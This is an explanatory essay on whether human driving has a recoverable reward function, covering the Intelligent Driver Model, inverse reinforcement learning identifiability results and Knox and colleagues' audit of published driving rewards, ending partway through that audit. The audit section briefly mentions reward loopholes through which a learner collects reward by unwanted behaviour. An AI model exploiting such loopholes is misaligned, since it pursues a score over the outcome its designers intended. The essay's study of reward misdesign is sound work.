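# Hand-written reward functions for driving: is there a human driving reward to recover, and what follows for imitation and reinforcement learning?

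## The argument and the concepts it uses

Longitudinal driving is the control of a vehicle's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead, but not its steering. Researchers have modelled how people do it since at least the 1950s. Cars have done part of it themselves since 1995, when Mitsubishi brought out the first commercial adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a following distance. *Car-Following Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) traces the models from early formulas borrowed from physics to machine learning.

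Reinforcement learning is one of the machine-learning approaches. A program drives, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for each step, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as high as it can. The reward function computes this score. Driving has no built-in score like those in Atari games, so engineers write the reward function by hand, for example with credit for speed and penalties for crashes and rough braking.

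Zhou and Laval (2019), in *Longitudinal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles and Its Impact on Congestion*, argued that writing the reward by hand changes the program's task from learning to drive as people do to learning to satisfy a rule that somebody wrote. How much that matters depends partly on whether human drivers have a reward of their own that a researcher could infer from their driving and use instead of the engineers' version.

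### A car behind a braking leader

Take a car that travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in steady motorway traffic when the car in front brakes. The driver has to decide how soon to slow down and how hard. A car-following model is a rule that gives the driver's acceleration at each moment from three quantities: the car's own speed, the gap, and the speed difference to the vehicle ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced one of the standard models, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways:

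$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the bumper-to-bumper gap, and $\Delta v$ the closing speed, positive when the follower is faster than the leader. The quantity $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants at that moment. Five parameters describe the driver:

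- $v_0$, the desired speed on an empty road;
- $T$, the time gap the driver likes to keep to the leader;
- $s_0$, the distance left to the next bumper in standing traffic;
- $a$, the maximum acceleration;
- $b$, the braking deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

The exponent 4 sets how sharply the acceleration decreases as the car nears its desired speed. Treiber and colleagues kept it at 4 throughout their paper, and Zhang and colleagues consider the exponent's lack of physical meaning the model's main weakness.

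With illustrative values of 30 m/s for the desired speed, 1.5 s for the time gap, 2 m for the standstill distance, and 1.5 m/s² for both $a$ and $b$, a driver travelling at a steady 25 m/s settles about 55 m behind the leader. If the leader then brakes to 22 m/s and the gap shrinks to 50 m, the closing speed of 3 m/s raises the desired gap from 39.5 m to 64.5 m, and the formula gives a deceleration of about 1.7 m/s². With the same gap and no speed difference, the deceleration would be less than 0.2 m/s², so nearly all of the braking is a response to the closing speed.

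The model's braking also depends on how urgent the situation is. A car approaching a standing obstacle at high speed needs a constant deceleration of at least $v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time, and the IDM brakes at roughly the square of that figure divided by $b$. When the car needs 1 m/s², the model brakes at only about 0.7 and leaves more of the braking for later. When it needs 2 m/s², the model brakes harder than necessary, at about 2.7, until the situation is back under control. This looks like purposeful driving, but the formula has no term for safety, comfort or arrival time and doesn't compare one course of action with another.

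### Policies, rewards and returns

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the IDM is a policy: a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A reward function works differently. It scores a step of driving and leaves open how to drive. For the braking scene an engineer might write

$$r_t = -w_1 (v_t - v_0)^2 - w_2 (s_t - s_0 - v_t T)^2 - w_3\, j_t^2 - w_4\, c_t$$

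where $j_t$ is jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), $c_t$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ fix how much speed is worth how much comfort. The learner maximises the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

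When the IDM driver in the example brakes at 1.7 m/s², the car is 5 m/s below its desired speed and 10.5 m further back than the hand-written target gap, so no term of the reward for that step favours braking. Braking improves the return only through the rewards of later steps, when the gap will have closed. The discount factor therefore helps determine when the car brakes. With ten decisions a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision ten seconds away weighs about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ it weighs less than a hundredth of one per cent. An engineer who chooses $\gamma$ to keep training stable also changes how the car drives.

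Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example of a task in which people can show what they want more easily than they can write down how to trade one aim against another. They gave this difficulty as a reason to avoid writing the trade-offs by hand. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, explains that an engineer who tries anyway needs a list of every relevant behaviour, from stopping at red lights to staying off the pavement, and a weight for each.

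Three families of methods start from human driving instead. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning in which a program learns to predict the action a human took in each recorded situation, though small errors can compound once the car drifts away from situations in the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. In a common version, the probability of a whole trajectory falls exponentially with its cost (the negative of its reward), and the program searches for the cost function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. An engineer can then use the inferred reward function for ordinary reinforcement learning. Adversarial imitation trains a policy against a classifier until the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's driving from human driving, without searching for a lasting reward function. The policy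 is rewarded during training for passing as human, but no engineer has specified how much to reward or penalise speed or jerk.

### From imitation to a written rule

Zhou and Laval, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, came to the subject through traffic congestion. They were concerned with string stability, the property that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back along a line of vehicles. In an unstable line, each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front, so light braking by one driver can bring cars further back to a stop. Human traffic is often unstable in this way, and so were the partly automated cars on sale in 2019, according to field experiments by Gunter and colleagues that included two Tesla models. Zhou and Laval wanted to know which learning methods could produce cars that damp these disturbances, and they found that the companies whose methods they could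 examine or guess at mostly used behaviour cloning.

They object to reinforcement learning in their discussion of learning methods, writing that adopting it changes the problem from imitating human demonstrations to "searching for a policy complying a hand-crafted reward rule". The journal version, *Review of Learning-Based Longitudinal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhou, Laval and colleagues, 2021), repeats the sentence with corrected grammar. In both versions, they add that the reward has to come from engineering experience and suit every driving scenario, and they warn that a policy trained in free-flowing traffic may behave badly in congestion.

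Zhou and Laval go further in an earlier passage of the 2019 version, where they say that a hand-written reward for safety and comfort is feasible in principle, but that "no studies have shown that a genuine reward function for human driving really exists". They are reporting a lack of evidence, not denying that such a reward exists, and they don't hold to the point very firmly. A few lines later they introduce IRL as a response to the implicit nature of the "true reward function" behind human driving, and in their outlook they suggest that rewards inferred in this way might improve our understanding of human drivers and lead to better car-following models. In the passage on reinforcement learning, the 2021 version replaces the sentence about a genuine reward with a remark that nobody seems yet to have learned string-stable planning for a single automated car. It also describes IRL as the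 recovery of "the implicit reward function of human driving".

The line between imitating and complying with a rule is blurred, because imitation has hand-made parts too. Somebody chooses the recordings, the error measure and the inputs, and Zhou and Laval themselves suspect that hand-selected inputs leave out things that drivers respond to, such as the particular stretch of road. IRL blurs the line further. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a person still decides what the reward can depend on, and the data determine only the weights. The argument still holds in a narrower form, because training penalizes a cloned policy for departing from the recorded human driving, while nothing in a reinforcement learner's training penalizes it for departing from human driving if it scores well.

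### The case for leaving the demonstrator behind

The same authors thought that departing from human driving might be the goal. They repeated three criticisms of imitation learning from *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019). Imitation needs a lot of costly human data. It teaches only what the demonstrators happened to show, and good drivers seldom get into danger, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. And because humans supply the correct answers, "it is impossible for an imitation learning policy to exceed human-level performance". Reinforcement learning does not have this limit. In 2019 Zhou and Laval wrote that it might be a good way to develop policies that outperform human drivers, and by 2021 Zhou and colleagues wrote that it "seems to be the only hope" of doing so.

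The word "impossible" is too strong, partly for a reason found in Zhou and Laval's 2019 survey. They cite earlier work by Laval and co-authors that traced stop-and-go waves to random errors in how drivers accelerate, and they advise designers of learned planners to keep such errors as small as possible. A policy that clones the average human response leaves out much of that randomness, so it could produce smoother traffic than the people it copied, without any reward function in its training. An imitator may also benefit from sensors that react faster than eyes, or from a designer who keeps only the best drivers' recordings. But imitation cannot by itself find a manoeuvre or a following strategy that no demonstrator used, and that may be the more important limit for damping traffic waves.

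The claim that reinforcement learning can outperform human drivers also needs a qualification. Chen and colleagues supported it by citing Atari games and go, where programs have surpassed the best humans, but conceded that there were few successes in complex urban driving. The rules of those games determine who has won. A driving policy can beat human drivers only by some measure, such as collisions, delay, fuel, or the growth of a speed disturbance along a platoon, and a policy that does better on one measure may do worse on another. The hand-written reward that lets reinforcement learning depart from imitation also defines "outperform" during training, so if the reward describes good driving poorly, a higher score does not mean better driving.

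### What "a human driving reward exists" can mean

Zhou and Laval do not define a "genuine" reward function, and the phrase can cover three claims that call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is descriptive: there is some reward function under which observed driving is optimal or nearly so. Without further conditions, this is true of almost any behaviour. For a driver who follows the IDM exactly, let the reward be minus the squared difference between the actual acceleration and the one the IDM prescribes. The driver scores zero at every step, which is the maximum, but the reward adds no information about driving beyond the IDM itself. The claim becomes interesting only with added conditions, for example that the function be short, stay fixed across situations, and predict driving in traffic that was not used to fit it. Recorded trajectories can test this stronger claim. Mathematical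 results are also relevant, because many different rewards can fit the same behaviour, so a good fit does not single one out.

A psychological reward is a quantity that drivers actually try to maximise, which is the most natural reading of "genuine". Good imitation is weak evidence that such a reward exists. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method ends with a policy that performs close to the expert, judged by the expert's unknown reward function, but they said it "may never recover the expert's reward function". Some car-following models describe drivers who maximise nothing. In the action-point models that Zhang and colleagues review, a driver reacts to a closing gap only when the image of the car ahead grows fast enough to notice. For a leader 1.8 m wide in the braking scene above, with a 50 m gap and a closing speed of 3 m/s, the visual angle grows by about 0.002 radians per second. If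 that is below the driver's threshold, the driver does nothing, and it would be a mistake to infer that they prefer short gaps. To tell whether drivers maximise a reward or rely on thresholds and habits, researchers need experiments that test what drivers can perceive, what they hold constant when conditions change, and whether they trade one aim against another at a steady rate.

The third claim, a normative one, is that some function correctly defines good driving, whoever drives. Recordings of human drivers cannot establish this, because people also tailgate and set off traffic jams. A car trained on a reward that perfectly explained human driving would help to cause those jams too. Evidence on outcomes such as crash rates, traffic flow and passenger comfort is relevant, but somebody still has to judge how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Zhou and Laval hope for cars that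 outperform human drivers, which requires a normative reward, at least for congestion. That goal would be unaffected if psychologists showed that drivers do not maximise any quantity. An engineer who wants a car to drive as people do, however, would then have only a descriptive reward or the recordings themselves to aim at.

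## What behaviour can reveal about a reward, in theory

Almost any driving is optimal under some reward function, so the harder questions are how many other reward functions fit equally well and what evidence would rule them out. Theorists have studied these questions assuming unlimited recordings, a driver whose policy never changes, and exact knowledge of how the vehicles respond. A larger dataset will not remove any ambiguity that remains under those assumptions.

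### Rewards that fit any driver

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave one of the earliest treatments in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy $\pi$ is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition in a few lines for rewards that depend only on the state, meaning the situation at one moment (here speed, gap and speed difference). In every state $s$, the driver's own action must lead to next states $s'$ that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action $a$ would lead to:

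$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ onwards for a driver who follows $\pi$. It is a linear function of the rewards, so doubling a solution gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition with equality, as does any other constant, because every way of driving then earns the same return. Under a constant reward, a careful driver and one who rams the car ahead are both optimal. (This holds for driving that never ends. If a collision ends the episode and no reward follows, a constant +1 per step favours staying on the road, and a constant −1 favours crashing early.)

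From the many rewards that fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell picked the one under which that policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it is the researcher's assumption and may not hold for a driver, who may care only slightly about something she always does.

Discarding constant rewards does not solve the problem. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that a large family of changes to a reward leaves the optimal policy alone in every environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build on that result. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, which they call a potential, and add its discounted change to the reward for each step:

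$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trip, the additions sum to $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \dots$. Everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the trip started and not on how anyone drove.

Suppose the potential is minus the distance in metres between the actual gap and the desired one, with $\gamma$ close to 1. A car that moves from 10 m to 8 m off target earns about two points, and loses them again if it drifts back. An engineer can add such a term to speed up training without changing which policy is best. A flat bonus for every step spent near the desired gap does not have this form, and it can change the best policy, for instance by making harsher braking worthwhile. The same cancellation is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward, because a person who enjoys closing in on the right gap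 for its own sake may drive exactly like a person who doesn't.

### Kalman's question for a linear driver

Control engineers met the problem decades earlier. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost, and for which quadratic costs it is optimal. A linear controller responds in proportion to each deviation from its target. A quadratic cost adds up weighted squares of the deviations and of the control effort.

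A simple car-following driver is a controller of this kind. Let the driver want a fixed gap (the IDM's desired gap grows with speed, but a fixed one keeps the algebra short). Let $e$ be the gap error in metres, positive when the car is too far back, and let $w = de/dt$ be the rate at which the gap is opening. The leader holds a constant speed, so the follower's acceleration $u$ gives $dw/dt = -u$. The driver follows the rule

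$$u = k_1 e + k_2 w$$

and accelerates when the gap is too large or opening. The candidate costs, which the driver would minimise over time without discounting, have the form

$$q_1 e^2 + 2q_{12}\,e w + q_2 w^2 + r u^2$$

The weight $q_1$ is for gap error, $q_2$ for speed difference and $r$ for acceleration. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal behaviour, so only their ratios matter.

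One way to find the weights starts from a cost that explains nothing, the squared departure from the driver's own rule. It is the counterpart of the reward built earlier from the IDM's own accelerations, and it makes any driver of this type optimal. Expanding the square and using the two rates of change above gives

$$(u-k_1e-k_2w)^2 = u^2 + k_1^2e^2 + (k_2^2-2k_1)\,w^2 + \frac{d}{dt}\left[k_1k_2e^2+2k_1ew+k_2w^2\right]$$

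The last term is a total derivative. Over a manoeuvre that ends at the desired gap with no speed difference, it contributes only minus the starting value of the bracket, which is the same for every driver who starts from the same position. It is a shaping term in continuous time. Dropping it leaves an ordinary cost on acceleration, gap error and speed difference, with $q_1/r = k_1^2$ and $q_2/r = k_2^2 - 2k_1$. Solved the other way round, the optimal gains are

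$$k_1=\sqrt{q_1/r}, \qquad k_2=\sqrt{q_2/r+2k_1}$$

The cross weight $q_{12}$ appears in neither formula, because $2q_{12}ew$ is itself the derivative of $q_{12}e^2$. No recording of this driver could reveal it.

Suppose a steady driver has $k_1 = 0.04$ and $k_2 = 0.6$. This driver accelerates at 0.4 m/s² when ten metres too far back with no speed difference, and brakes at 1.8 m/s² when at the right gap but closing at 3 m/s. The formulas give $q_1/r = 0.0016$ and $q_2/r = 0.28$, so the reward penalises an acceleration of 1 m/s² as much as a gap error of 25 m or a speed difference of about 1.9 m/s. These weights plausibly describe someone who dislikes speed differences and is relaxed about distance.

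Suppose a brisk driver has $k_1 = 0.1$ and $k_2 = 0.4$. Starting 10 m too far back, this driver closes the gap, overshoots by about 0.8 m and settles. The behaviour is stable and looks normal, but $q_2/r = 0.16 - 0.2 = -0.04$, so no cost of this form with non-negative weights explains it. The formula still works with a negative weight, but it then implies that the driver likes speed differences, which few people would accept as a motive.

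So a restricted form of reward can fail, whereas the squared-departure cost never does. For the steady driver, the squared-departure cost and the sensible-looking cost differ only by the shaping term, so they give the same ranking of all manoeuvres that start alike and settle. As long as the driver stays in this car behind this leader, the driving provides no evidence for one cost over the other.

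A car trained on either cost would not be string-stable. A follower with a fixed desired gap and positive gains always amplifies slow fluctuations in the leader's speed. The steady driver amplifies fluctuations with a period above about 22 seconds, and an automated car trained on a cost that fits this driver perfectly would do the same.

The verdict on the brisk driver also depends on how much weight the driver puts on the future, which nobody has observed. Let later costs shrink at a rate $\rho$ per second. The same algebra then gives

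$$\frac{q_2}{r} = k_2^2 - 2k_1 + \rho k_2, \qquad \frac{q_1 + \rho\,q_{12}}{r} = k_1^2 + \rho k_1(k_2+\rho)$$

Ten decisions a second with $\gamma = 0.99$ correspond to a discount rate of about 0.1 per second. Assuming that rate changes the inferred weights even though the driving is the same. The brisk driver's weight on speed difference rises from −0.04 to zero, so the driver now counts as rational and cares only about distance and smoothness. The steady driver's weight on gap error rises from 0.0016 to 0.0044 if the cross weight is zero.

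### What a second setting adds

Three accounts of the steady driver's reward predict the same behaviour in the car, so even another year of data from the car would not help choose between them. An afternoon in a loaded van, where the same pedal movement produces half the acceleration, would distinguish them because they predict different pedal gains there. If the driver minimises departures from a fixed pedal rule, the gains stay at 0.04 on gap error and 0.6 on speed difference. If the driver dislikes acceleration itself, both gains double, to 0.08 and 1.2, so that the van moves as the car did. If the driver dislikes pedal effort, the gain on gap error stays at 0.04 and the gain on speed difference rises to about 0.66.

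This is also why it matters to recover the driver's own reward rather than any reward that fits the driver's behaviour. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will predict the new behaviour badly. Zhou and Laval's warning about policies trained in free-flowing traffic concerns the same risk.

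For drivers whose choices are noisy, Cao and colleagues proved a general result. Their driver maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$, so every action has some probability and better actions have more. Given such a policy, one may choose any function $v$ of the state whatever, and

$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

is a reward function that produces exactly that policy, with $v$ as the driver's value function. A count shows how much freedom this leaves. Divide car-following into 20 speeds, 20 gaps and 20 speed differences, which makes 8,000 states, and allow seven accelerations. The reward table has 56,000 entries. The policy supplies only 48,000 independent numbers, because the seven probabilities in each state have to sum to one. The other 8,000 are free, one for each state. A driver may choose to brake because braking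 is pleasant now or because of the situation it leads to, and a single policy doesn't separate the two.

When two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different vehicle dynamics, their policies together generally determine that reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. Given a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their procedure reproduced the policy almost perfectly in six runs but got the reward wrong. When they added a second policy, produced by the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25, the procedure recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

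In one respect, the van is not "sufficiently different". The gap error changes at the rate $w$ in every vehicle, so the cross-weight term is still a shaping term in the van, and behaviour does not determine $q_{12}$. A second discount rate helps, because behaviour fixes the sum $q_1 + \rho q_{12}$, and two known discount rates give two equations for $q_1$ and $q_{12}$. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions of this kind for two and three experts.

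Even a unique solution to the equations may be sensitive to small errors, as Cao and colleagues warn. Suppose two drivers share the steady driver's cost but have discount rates of 0.10 and 0.11 per second. An error of about 2 per cent in one of the two sums then shifts the inferred $q_1$ by about a fifth of that sum. Nobody can set a human driver's discount rate or measure it directly, so changing the vehicle or the road is the more practical experiment, provided the driver has had time to adapt and wants the same things before and after the change.

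Researchers can also narrow the set of possible rewards by restricting the reward's form. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends on the state and not on the action, one policy can be enough to identify it, under conditions on how states connect. But they also show that for many policies no such reward exists. The recovery theorem for adversarial IRL relies on a related restriction. A state-only reward is awkward for driving because the discomfort of hard braking depends on the action, unless the researcher adds the current acceleration to the state. When the task has a known end point, the reward stays the same over time and the reward at the end is known, changes in behaviour as the end approaches can also supply the missing information.

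In a comparison by Skalse and colleagues, noisy demonstrators reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. A perfect driver shows only which action is best in each state, not how much worse the others are. The noisy driver in their analysis is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, and how often the driver chooses a worse action shows how much worse it is. If such a driver brakes gently three times as often as hard in the same situation, the difference in value is $\ln 3$ divided by $\beta$, a parameter that sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. The driver's behaviour still doesn't determine shaping or, where the reward may depend on the next state, how the reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action.

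That last freedom matters when the traffic changes. Suppose that after the follower eases off, the leader brakes again one time in ten. Taking 9 points off the reward when the leader brakes and adding 1 when it doesn't leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the driver behaves the same way. In denser traffic, where the leader brakes three times in ten, the same edit lowers the expected reward by 2 points. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new traffic has different probabilities, edits like this can produce any expected rewards at all, even though the edited reward was indistinguishable from the true one in the old traffic. The theorem depends on letting the reward refer to the next state. Forbidding this removes the freedom, but then the researcher has decided what a driver can care about.

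This ambiguity matters for new traffic and new vehicles, and for any claim about what drivers want. As Skalse and colleagues point out, it doesn't matter to an engineer who wants only an optimal policy for the setting in which the recordings were made, because every reward compatible with a correctly modelled driver leads to one.

People can also provide evidence by comparing short clips of driving. If the probability of preferring one clip follows a Boltzmann model of the difference in total reward, then unlimited comparisons of clips of all lengths determine the reward of every possible step, leaving no ambiguity from shaping. If people instead always choose the clip with the higher total reward, comparisons reveal only how the clips rank, and many more reward functions fit. Both results depend on how people turn preferences into choices, which the researcher has to assume.

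### When the researcher's model of the driver is wrong

Every theorem so far assumes that the researcher knows how the driver turns a reward into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three models in common use: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and maximisation of reward plus randomness. They note that human data differ observably from data generated by such models, and they work out exactly when the difference is harmless.

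Let $g$ be the process that turns the driver's true reward $R^*$ into behaviour, and $f$ the process that the researcher assumes. With unlimited data, the researcher infers a reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. If $f$ differs from $g$, the error is harmless as long as $R_H$ always ranks policies in the same order as $R^*$. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by shaping, by multiplication with a positive number, or by spreading reward differently over next states. A wrong $f$ is therefore safe when it produces the same behaviour as $g$ applied to a reward altered in one of those ways, provided that assuming $g$ would itself have recovered the order.

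A misjudged noise level passes this test. If the researcher assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver is half as reliable as the driver really is, the inferred reward is twice the true one, and doubling a reward doesn't change which policies it favours.

If the researcher assumes the wrong discount factor, the set of rewards that reproduce the observed behaviour may not contain the true one. For example, if the steady driver doesn't discount and the researcher assumes a rate of 0.1 per second, the inferred weight on speed difference is 0.34 instead of 0.28, and no choice of the free cross weight brings the true cost back into the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves a general version of this result for rewards inferred from several experts' policies. It recommends inferring the discount factors together with the reward, and finds that both are easier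 to identify when the experts differ a lot from one another.

People may not discount at a constant rate. Psychologists often model them as discounting hyperbolically, so that value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that for any reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour in a non-exponential agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. Suppose an engineer correctly models drivers as hyperbolic discounters and infers a reward from their behaviour. A standard reinforcement learner trained on that reward could still learn the wrong policy, because it discounts exponentially.

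Since a perfectly accurate model of behaviour is out of reach, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a mostly accurate one is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for an error to be tolerable in a wide class of models. It covers small changes to the observed policy and wrong parameter values in more detail.

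For the linear driver, a small change in the policy can reverse the sign of a reward weight. With $k_1 = 0.1$ and no discounting, $q_2$, the weight on speed differences, changes sign where $k_2$ is about 0.447. If $k_2$ is measured as 0.45, $q_2$ is 0.0025 and the driver slightly dislikes speed differences, but if it is measured as 0.44, $q_2$ is −0.0064 and the driver likes them. These weights are so close that a policy computed from them would hardly change. But a researcher asking whether the driver maximises a sensible reward would get opposite answers from measurements about 2 per cent apart.

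### Preferences and mistakes

A driver follows at 20 m on a motorway at 25 m/s, a time gap of 0.8 seconds. The driver may judge the risk correctly and accept it to save time, or may want as much safety as everyone else but underestimate how long the car takes to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right in such cases, no matter how much of it we observe or in how many environments.

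They describe a person by a pair: a reward function $R$, and a planner $p$ that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and ignorance. A pair is compatible with the observed policy if $p(R)$ equals that policy. Their first theorem is easy to prove. Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy. So without some limit on the planner, observing behaviour does not narrow down the reward. A machine that tried to serve the person without knowing the reward could do very badly. For any policy it adopted, some candidate reward would make its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) at least half the worst regret possible.

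The usual response to a result of this type is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and they find three absurd pairs that do about as well as any. For a driver who follows the IDM, they would be:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that outputs the IDM whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for the acceleration the IDM prescribes and 0 for any other, with a planner that greedily takes the best immediate reward;
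- the negative of that reward, with a planner that greedily takes the worst.

In any compatible pair, however sensible, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A few more lines of code are enough to construct each absurd pair from that policy, so no sensible pair can be simpler than an absurd one by more than those few lines. A similar argument applies to reversing the reward. If the recordings are compatible with a competent driver who wants to avoid crashes, they are also compatible with a driver who wants to crash and gets every decision exactly wrong, and the second description is only slightly longer than the first.

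The proofs need a programming language in which operations like "take the negative" are short, which is a mild condition. The further claim that sensible pairs are substantially more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture with qualitative support. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a sensible pair has to quantify every bias in every situation, that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple recipe. The case against simplicity as a guide holds without the conjecture, because if a reward and its negative are about equally simple, simplicity gives no basis for choosing between them.

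The theorem is less damaging for driving than it may sound. Suppose one short reward and one planner correctly predicted how a driver handles the car, the van, dense traffic and the approach to an exit. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would still apply, because even if the shortest program for the driver's policy contained that reward and planner, someone could label the whole program "planner" and set the reward to zero. But compressing the driver's behaviour in this way would be a real finding about the driver, and most researchers would take it as some evidence for a psychological reward. The theorem shows that they would need an assumption from outside the recordings to call one part of the program a reward and to decide its sign.

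Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. People obviously make such assumptions, and they must share some of them, because they often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann are fairly hopeful about finding a small set that would be enough. Earlier researchers had assumed that people are rational apart from random noise, which fails when the errors are systematic. For example, a driver who misjudges stopping distance every day looks like one who prefers to be close. Others had modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or hyperbolic discounting, and inferred them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann single out a paper then under review as a promising first try. Its method starts with a noisily rational planner that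 has many adjustable parameters, and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

Evidence about how a decision came about can also help. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confident manner that he will. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, and someone who could inspect it might be able to tell which reward she has. They add that this only works if the inspector understands what the parts of her reasoning stand for.

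A researcher can study the motorway driver in the same way, by testing how well the driver judges stopping distance, or by showing the driver the true figure and seeing whether the gap grows. If it does, the natural explanation is that the driver had misjudged the distance, assuming the figure changed what the driver believed and not what the driver wanted. Few people would dispute that assumption, or the assumption that drivers don't want to crash. Together with limits on reaction time and eyesight, such assumptions quickly rule out the absurd pairs, but they are less useful for estimating the size of the error. A researcher who allows drivers to misjudge stopping distance by up to 10 per cent will attribute most of a 0.8-second gap to preference, while one who allows 50 per cent can attribute much of it to error, and the trajectories fit both explanations.

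## Audits of published driving rewards

An engineer can write a reward by hand without inferring what drivers want, but the reward can still conflict with judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) looked for such conflicts in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for automated driving. They included all 13 papers they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus six from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. The tasks include speed control, steering, lane changes and junctions.

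They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 papers as "focus papers" and tried to fully reconstruct their reward functions, mostly by writing to the researchers who wrote them. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

Their eight checks ask whether:

1. the reward encourages particular ways of driving and not only good outcomes (unsafe shaping);
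2. it ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one people agree on;
3. it accepts more risk than people would;
4. a learner can collect reward through behaviour nobody wants (a loophole);
5. it leaves out an outcome that matters;
6. it counts the same outcome twice;
7. the designer tuned it by watching what a learner did with it;
8. the published description of the task is incomplete.

Failing any of the first five means the reward has a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning. An earlier version, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), counted a missing outcome only as a warning. The researchers judged that all ten focus rewards leave out at least one of eight outcomes, though they call this judgement highly subjective. The outcomes are progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world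 outside the car.

### Rewarding the method instead of the result

The first check follows the standard textbooks' advice to reward what you want achieved, not how you think the learner should achieve it. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards broke this rule and thought two more arguably did. The rewards gave credit for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised leaving the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel or changing lanes.

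A penalty on lane changes can discourage a car from moving away from danger. In a reward by Huegle and colleagues, the car earns 1 point every two seconds, minus the fraction by which its speed differs from the desired speed, and loses 0.01 for each lane change. If the driver in the next lane starts to swerve, the car loses 0.01 by moving one lane further away and gains nothing unless it can then travel closer to its desired speed, so the best policy is to stay put. Collisions appear to be impossible in the task they studied, so the penalty does little harm there. If an engineer used the reward on a real road and added a collision penalty of 10, the car would change lanes only when that lowered the chance of a crash by more than about one in a thousand.

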